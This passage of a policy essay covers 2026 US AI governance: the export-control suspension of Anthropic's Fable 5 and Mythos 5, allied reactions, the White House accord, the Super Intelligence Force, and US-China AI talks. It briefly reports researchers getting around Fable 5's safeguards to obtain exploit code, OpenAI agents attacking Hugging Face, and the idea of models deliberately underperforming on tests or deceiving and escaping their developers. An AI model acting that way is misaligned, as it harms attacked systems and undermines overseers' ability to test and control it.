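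Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House called them in for a briefing, and that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the details. In September, a coalition of campaigners asked for the framework to be published. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress, which was writing laws on the same subject, needed to see it.

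The secrecy is partly justified. A company that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the US government worries about most. But other governments cannot adopt a benchmark they have never seen. If the United States wants shared testing standards, it will have to show at least its allies how it decides that a model is dangerous.

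### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Trump administration used export controls to impose something very close to it. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models the company had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

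News reports variously described a ban on foreigners and a complete shutdown, and both were accurate. The US government's directive applied only to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company then switched the models off for everyone because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official also confirmed to the press the existence of the Commerce Department's letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

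The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The letter also covered "deemed" exports, meaning the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

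The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied China very little. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have feared that the same method would eventually give access to the far more dangerous abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details, which makes the government's reasoning hard to judge.

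The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but Anthropic made the promises while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market, so "voluntary" overstates how freely it agreed. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

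A state can therefore gain a good deal of control over frontier AI without owning or paying for it. In the first real case, officials used export law rather than the Defense Production Act, which Hastings-Woodhouse had expected a government to use. They controlled who could use a finished model but left Anthropic free to decide what to train next. In a state-directed project, the government would also decide what to train, which matters more for loss of control because a model can escape or deceive its developers before anyone outside has used it.

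The directive, which applied to Anthropic for 18 days, also showed what security clearances might do to a national project. Many of the laboratories' researchers are foreign-born, and although some will have become citizens, a rule against foreign nationals would still exclude many of the people who build the models. A secret project would have to work under such a rule for years.

### How allies reacted

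Britain asked for an exemption from the June controls and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The British government lost access even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

President Emmanuel Macron said at that week's G7 meeting in France that "we won't buy any models" from companies whose products could vanish overnight, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American AI. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists calls for European independence in AI from the French centrist Gabriel Attal and from Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead far-right parties.

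Europe would struggle to act on those calls. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, wrote in a research note that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, against 75 per cent for the United States. The US government may conclude that its allies have no other suppliers. But Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, points out that the administration also wants the world to buy American AI, and an importer that has lost access once will be more interested in alternatives.

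The episode strengthens the case for the physical controls in MacAskill's multinational project, which are meant to stop America from shutting its partners out. The allies had no such protection in June 2026, and Aschenbrenner's coalition would leave them in much the same position. China could hardly rely on an American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence when even Britain, an ally, could not keep its access to a commercial product.

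The crisis lasted only 18 days, too little time to see whether governments would change what they buy or build. Angry remarks at a summit commit governments to little. The US government's refusal of Britain's request is stronger evidence, because it was a decision about an actual ally.

### A company that said no

An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is relevant to the danger of concentrated power. Anthropic does not let customers use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted those limits lifted, and the company refused. According to DW, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and warned that it might end deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic took the matter to court.

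Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that the company was claiming powers that belong to a government. Many supporters of state control would agree with him that elected officials, rather than a chief executive, should decide how the army uses AI. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a merger is a reason against state control. Within a single state project, the officials asking for surveillance tools and the managers supplying them would work for the same president, so nobody would have a contract to refuse or a reason to sue. The dispute shows that private ownership can check a government, although one company's refusal protects no one if its competitors accept the same terms.

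### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal safety controls, bring in outside auditors and make a committee of each company's board responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. A company that found a competitor ignoring it could do little except complain, so the accord does not reliably counter the pressure to cut precautions that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

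The same day, Trump ordered government departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The change could cause confusion abroad. Some analysts expect states to go to war over superintelligence in its usual sense, but official American documents now use nearly the same word for ordinary AI, such as customer-service chatbots. A foreign analyst who searched these documents for signs of a crash programme would find many, almost all of them meaningless, and might miss a real one.

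On 4 October Trump added a Super Intelligence Force, which is a committee rather than the project that Aschenbrenner predicted, despite its name. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that its main task is to write a report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, and that it will not be a research laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include the vice-president and the defence secretary, and it will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

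The report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation might do. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported, from accounts of the group's charter, that the members will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a rule would be modest compared with those in aviation or nuclear power, but it would go further than the voluntary June framework. Two Democratic members of Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable protections.

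Officials still expect the industry to manage most of the risk, according to *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, a Hindustan Times summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. They may extend the group's work beyond 120 days or hand its functions to a government agency. Clayton, who now coordinates American AI policy, told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that leading would make other risks easier to address. Aschenbrenner describes the same sequence, in which the lead comes first and safety later.

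Putting an intelligence chief in charge has a practical advantage, since his agencies know most about foreign spying on the laboratories. It could also make a later agreement harder, because the armed forces and intelligence agencies are the parts of any government least likely to welcome foreign inspectors. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants thought it nearly as likely as not that these bodies would control any American project, and Clayton's appointment is slight evidence that they would.

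### How far Beijing directs Chinese AI

China's government has more control over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones. Since August 2023, developers have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment that covers political content before offering them to the public. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. The state could therefore obtain a company's best model without nationalising the company.

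The Chinese government also funds some of the industry. In January 2025 state investors set up an AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). That is a lot for start-ups, but less than a thirtieth of one year of Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget. The next month President Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with the heads of private companies, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, apparently because they feared the researchers would reveal secrets or be arrested.

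The Chinese government's main plan points towards wide use of AI rather than a race to superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI devices and agents through more than 70 per cent of the economy's key areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chessen and Martell want something similar for the United States. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large Chinese companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for their market. That decision supports Chinese chipmakers in the long run but leaves AI developers with less computing power now, which a government near the end of a race to AGI would probably avoid.

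None of this public evidence shows a single national project. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers compete with one another and publish the weights of many of their best models. Dean expects Beijing to combine the country's computing power in a national effort, but it has not visibly done so.

The absence of public evidence does not rule out a secret Chinese AGI project, since the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years. An AGI project would be harder to hide in one respect, because it would need advanced chips and well-known researchers, both in limited supply, and rival companies would notice if these disappeared. A small state laboratory that studied promising methods and waited for better chips could stay hidden much longer.

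### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments had talked about AI before 2026, without much result. Their officials held one formal meeting on its risks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want.

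In 2025 the United States and China moved apart on international rules for AI. In July, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Li's proposal would not have limited frontier training, so American suspicion did not block a treaty that would have done so. But Kratsios's position would rule out most agreements that need an international inspectorate.

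Direct talks between the United States and China proved easier. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names matters little, but negotiators who later wanted to limit superintelligence would need both sides to define the word the same way. Neither the channel nor the dialogue is known to limit what either country may build, or to let either inspect the other's data centres.

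If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, an incident channel would let American officials explain quickly, which might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But officials can only explain an accident they know about. Had the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July struck a Chinese company instead, American officials would have depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. The reporting duty that Clayton's group is considering would therefore make the channel more useful. A state project would give officials the information directly, but they might be slower to tell China about an accident that was their own.

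### State control and diplomacy side by side

These events somewhat support the view that a state can increase its control over AI and still negotiate. Beijing agreed to talks even though the June suspension came before the September summit, and the talks did not stop Trump from appointing an intelligence chief to keep America ahead. As with the Outer Space Treaty, the two governments could cooperate because they did not try to restrict the race itself.

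The support is weak, because neither side has asked the other for anything difficult. The United States has not merged its laboratories or announced a programme to build superintelligence, so nobody has seen how China would respond. Nor has it asked China to open a data centre to American inspectors in return for access to an American one. The world is still in the top row of the earlier table, where companies build the most advanced AI. It has moved slightly towards an agreement, and the American state slightly towards a project, but no government has yet tried a true national AGI project or accepted a binding limit on training.
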